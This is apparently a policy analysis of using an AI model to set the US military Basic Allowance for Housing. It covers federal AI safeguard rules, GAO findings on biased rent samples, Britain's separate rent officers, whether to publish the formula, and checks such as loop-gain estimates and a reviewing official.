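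The department might also be able to avoid the high-impact category. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that under this reading a tool can significantly affect an outcome without being subject to the safeguards. The guidance is about hiring, but the department could apply the same argument to BAH.

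That argument is convincing only if someone does the review. Checking 14,400 rates at five minutes each would take 1,200 hours. Checking the roughly 1,800 local rent estimates behind them would take a manageable 150 hours, but a model that set a rate for each rank directly might not produce those estimates.

The safeguards also have a gap for pilots, which OMB exempts if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where feasible. A pilot in 15 housing areas of average size would have the department paying AI-set rates to about 50,000 people. People should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible, but a service member who opted out would still rent in a market where other tenants received the new rate.

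The Department of Defense is also exempt from listing its individual uses of AI in the inventories that other agencies publish, but Section 624 would still require it to explain how it calculated BAH.

### What GAO found in the existing process

The process that an AI model would join has already had problems. GAO reported in 2021 that housing offices and the contractor chose homes for the BAH survey by judgement rather than at random. Samples chosen this way cannot support the department's claim of 95 per cent confidence in its medians, and officials agreed to correct it. The 5.1 per cent standard error implied by that claim is therefore a target, and the real errors could be larger.

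The choice of homes also seems to have affected the result. A study by the contractor found that, from 2010 to 2014, rents collected by military housing offices were 11.6 per cent higher than those the contractor collected itself, after allowing for the type of home, the area and the year. Staff who help families find housing may prefer better homes, but the contractor's figures may also have been too low.

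The housing offices alone supplied 26 per cent of the homes sampled for the 2020 rates. If a quarter of the homes in every sample had rents that were 11.6 per cent too high, the medians would be roughly 3 per cent too high, which would cost about $900 million a year at 2026 spending. A model trained on those rents would learn their bias, and testing it on more such rents would not reveal the bias.

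After the contractor's 2015 study, the department began checking for this bias every year, but GAO still found signs of it in the 2020 data. The department had also gone more than ten years without updating the table that links ranks to types of home. Its compensation office both adjusted the local housing costs and approved the final rates, after representatives of the military services reviewed them.

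GAO now lists all three of its recommendations to the department as implemented. The department tried a commercial dataset to enlarge its samples, corrected its guidance and set up a process to monitor bias. These are improvements, but none of the recommendations called for a test of whether BAH itself affects rents.

### The British division of work

Britain separates the measurement of rents from the decision about what to pay. Parliament created rent officers in 1965 to register "fair rents" for protected tenants, and they originally worked within local councils. They must now by law collect data on rents and supply the Local Housing Allowance (LHA) rates each year to the Department for Work and Pensions, according to the Valuation Office Agency (2023). The same data feed into official price statistics, so other users might notice if something went wrong.

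This makes it harder for the department that pays the benefit to choose rents that suit it. Ministers can still ignore the results, as they have done during the freezes, and the agency does not list estimating LHA's effect on rents among its duties.

Under a similar arrangement for BAH, a statistical agency could choose the homes and calculate the medians, while the Department of Defense decided what counts as adequate housing and set the final rate. That would fit CNA's advice to keep the housing standard under government control. It would also give the department an independent figure to compare with the model's.

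### Whether to publish the formula

Publishing the method would let outsiders look for errors and might make members trust the rates more. MOAA's *DoD Needs to Improve How It Calculates BAH, Auditors Say* reports a concern that the process seems subjective and may differ between bases. Even some housing office staff who collected the rent data told GAO that they could not reproduce the rates for their own areas, and they did not know that the department made further adjustments.

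In the Department of Defense review, CNA argued against fully publishing how BAH is set. BAH depends on proprietary data and many smoothing adjustments, so CNA thought publishing everything would be difficult and probably would not make the process seem more transparent. A simpler method based mostly on public data could be more open. But CNA doubted that the department could ever commit fully to a published method, because any method will sometimes give odd results, and service members would complain if officials could not correct them.

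Officials sometimes need to make corrections, as when the department adjusted 28 per cent of the local housing costs behind the 2020 rates. They can publish a formula and still depart from it, as long as they say when and why. For example, they could report that the formula gave $2,100 for one type of home and that they used $2,000 because the sample contained only nine homes. Researchers would also need the original figure to estimate the loop gain.

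Another objection is that landlords might use the formula to push up the rate. GAO found that managers of large apartment complexes could report to the survey what they would charge for a type of home even if none was vacant, so they might lose no money by quoting a high rent. The contractor accepted up to four homes of each type from one property. If a sample has 30 homes with rents $20 apart, and a manager raises four quotes from below the median to the top of the range, the median rises by $80.

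The rates, the survey months and the use of the median are already public, so secrecy about them would not prevent this. Keeping the sampled buildings confidential would be more useful, as would counting only rents that a tenant has agreed to pay or a landlord has publicly advertised. Auditors can check the confidential samples, as GAO did when it compared the samples with their targets.

Section 624 requires only the method and the types of data sources, so the department could comply without releasing the data or the model's code. That is a reasonable minimum if outside auditors can see the data and code.

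### What different checks would catch

No single check would deal with both bad data and real rent increases that the rate has caused. The table compares five possible duties.

| Duty | What it could catch | What it would miss | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop anyone who gains from a higher rate from choosing the rents | Inflated or selective data | Real rent increases caused by the rate | Inference, extending the price-fixing bar |
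| Estimate the loop gain every year | A strong loop | A weak loop, at least for several years | Inference |
| Run a conventional survey beside the model | Errors in the model or its listings | The loop | Inference from CNA's advice on monitoring |
| Limit or review large yearly changes | Sudden errors | Slow drift | Existing BAH practice |
| Name an official who can reject a rate | Implausible rates | Problems that do not show up in the official's data | Partly OMB's rules |

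A survey can use the housing offices' local knowledge while keeping the data separate from the people who gain from the rate. The offices could identify unsuitable neighbourhoods and types of building before the survey starts, and someone else could draw homes at random from the rest. Companies that run privatised military housing should not supply rent data, since their income depends on the allowance.

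Information can also leak from the government to the vendor. OMB's memo, in AGORA's copy, recommends contracts that stop vendors from using government data to improve their commercial products without permission. A BAH contract should apply this restriction to the coming year's rates, because a contractor that also sold rent-setting software could otherwise build those rates into its recommendations before anyone else saw them.

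Estimating the loop gain each year is the only one of the five duties aimed directly at the loop, but the estimate would be imprecise. Even a randomised experiment in all 300 housing areas would have a margin of error of about 20 cents per dollar after one year. Ten independent years of such data would reduce the margin to about 6 cents (20 ÷ √10). The department should therefore publish a range, combine the evidence over time, and avoid changing the rate in response to each new estimate. Someone other than the model's builder should produce the estimate, because the builder could lose the contract if the figure is high.

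The parallel survey would be cheap, at roughly $425,000 a year for a quarter of the areas if the price of the present contract fell in proportion. It could show, for example, that the model was relying on advertised rents that nobody paid. But if landlords have raised rents because of the allowance, the surveyors will find the higher rents too. CNA's advice to watch for unexplained trends has the same weakness, because rising rents would appear to explain the rising rate.

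The department already looks more closely at housing costs that are more than 15 per cent above or 10 per cent below the previous year's, and sometimes caps the change. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but a rate that rose 14.9 per cent a year would double in five years without crossing the upper threshold. The loop gains estimated so far would add much less than 14.9 per cent a year.

A strict cap would also hurt members when rents really jump. If the department had capped San Diego's 32.1 per cent increase in 2023 at 15 per cent, the E-5 rate would have been 13 per cent lower than the one it paid. *Reassessing the Basic Allowance for Housing for Army Personnel* (Asch, Ward and Absher, 2025) recommends making the BAH method more resilient in fast-changing markets. That is a good reason to use the thresholds to start a review, not as fixed limits.

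An official who can reject the model's rate needs another rate to use instead. About a million people expect their allowance in January, so if the only alternative were to pay nothing, the official would almost always accept the model's figure. The department could decide in advance to use the conventional survey where there is one, and elsewhere to use last year's rate adjusted by a public rent index.

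The official should have to publish the reasons for each rejection and should not be responsible for the allowance budget. Even a small cut in the rates saves a lot of money, which could tempt a budget official to find fault with rates just because they are expensive.
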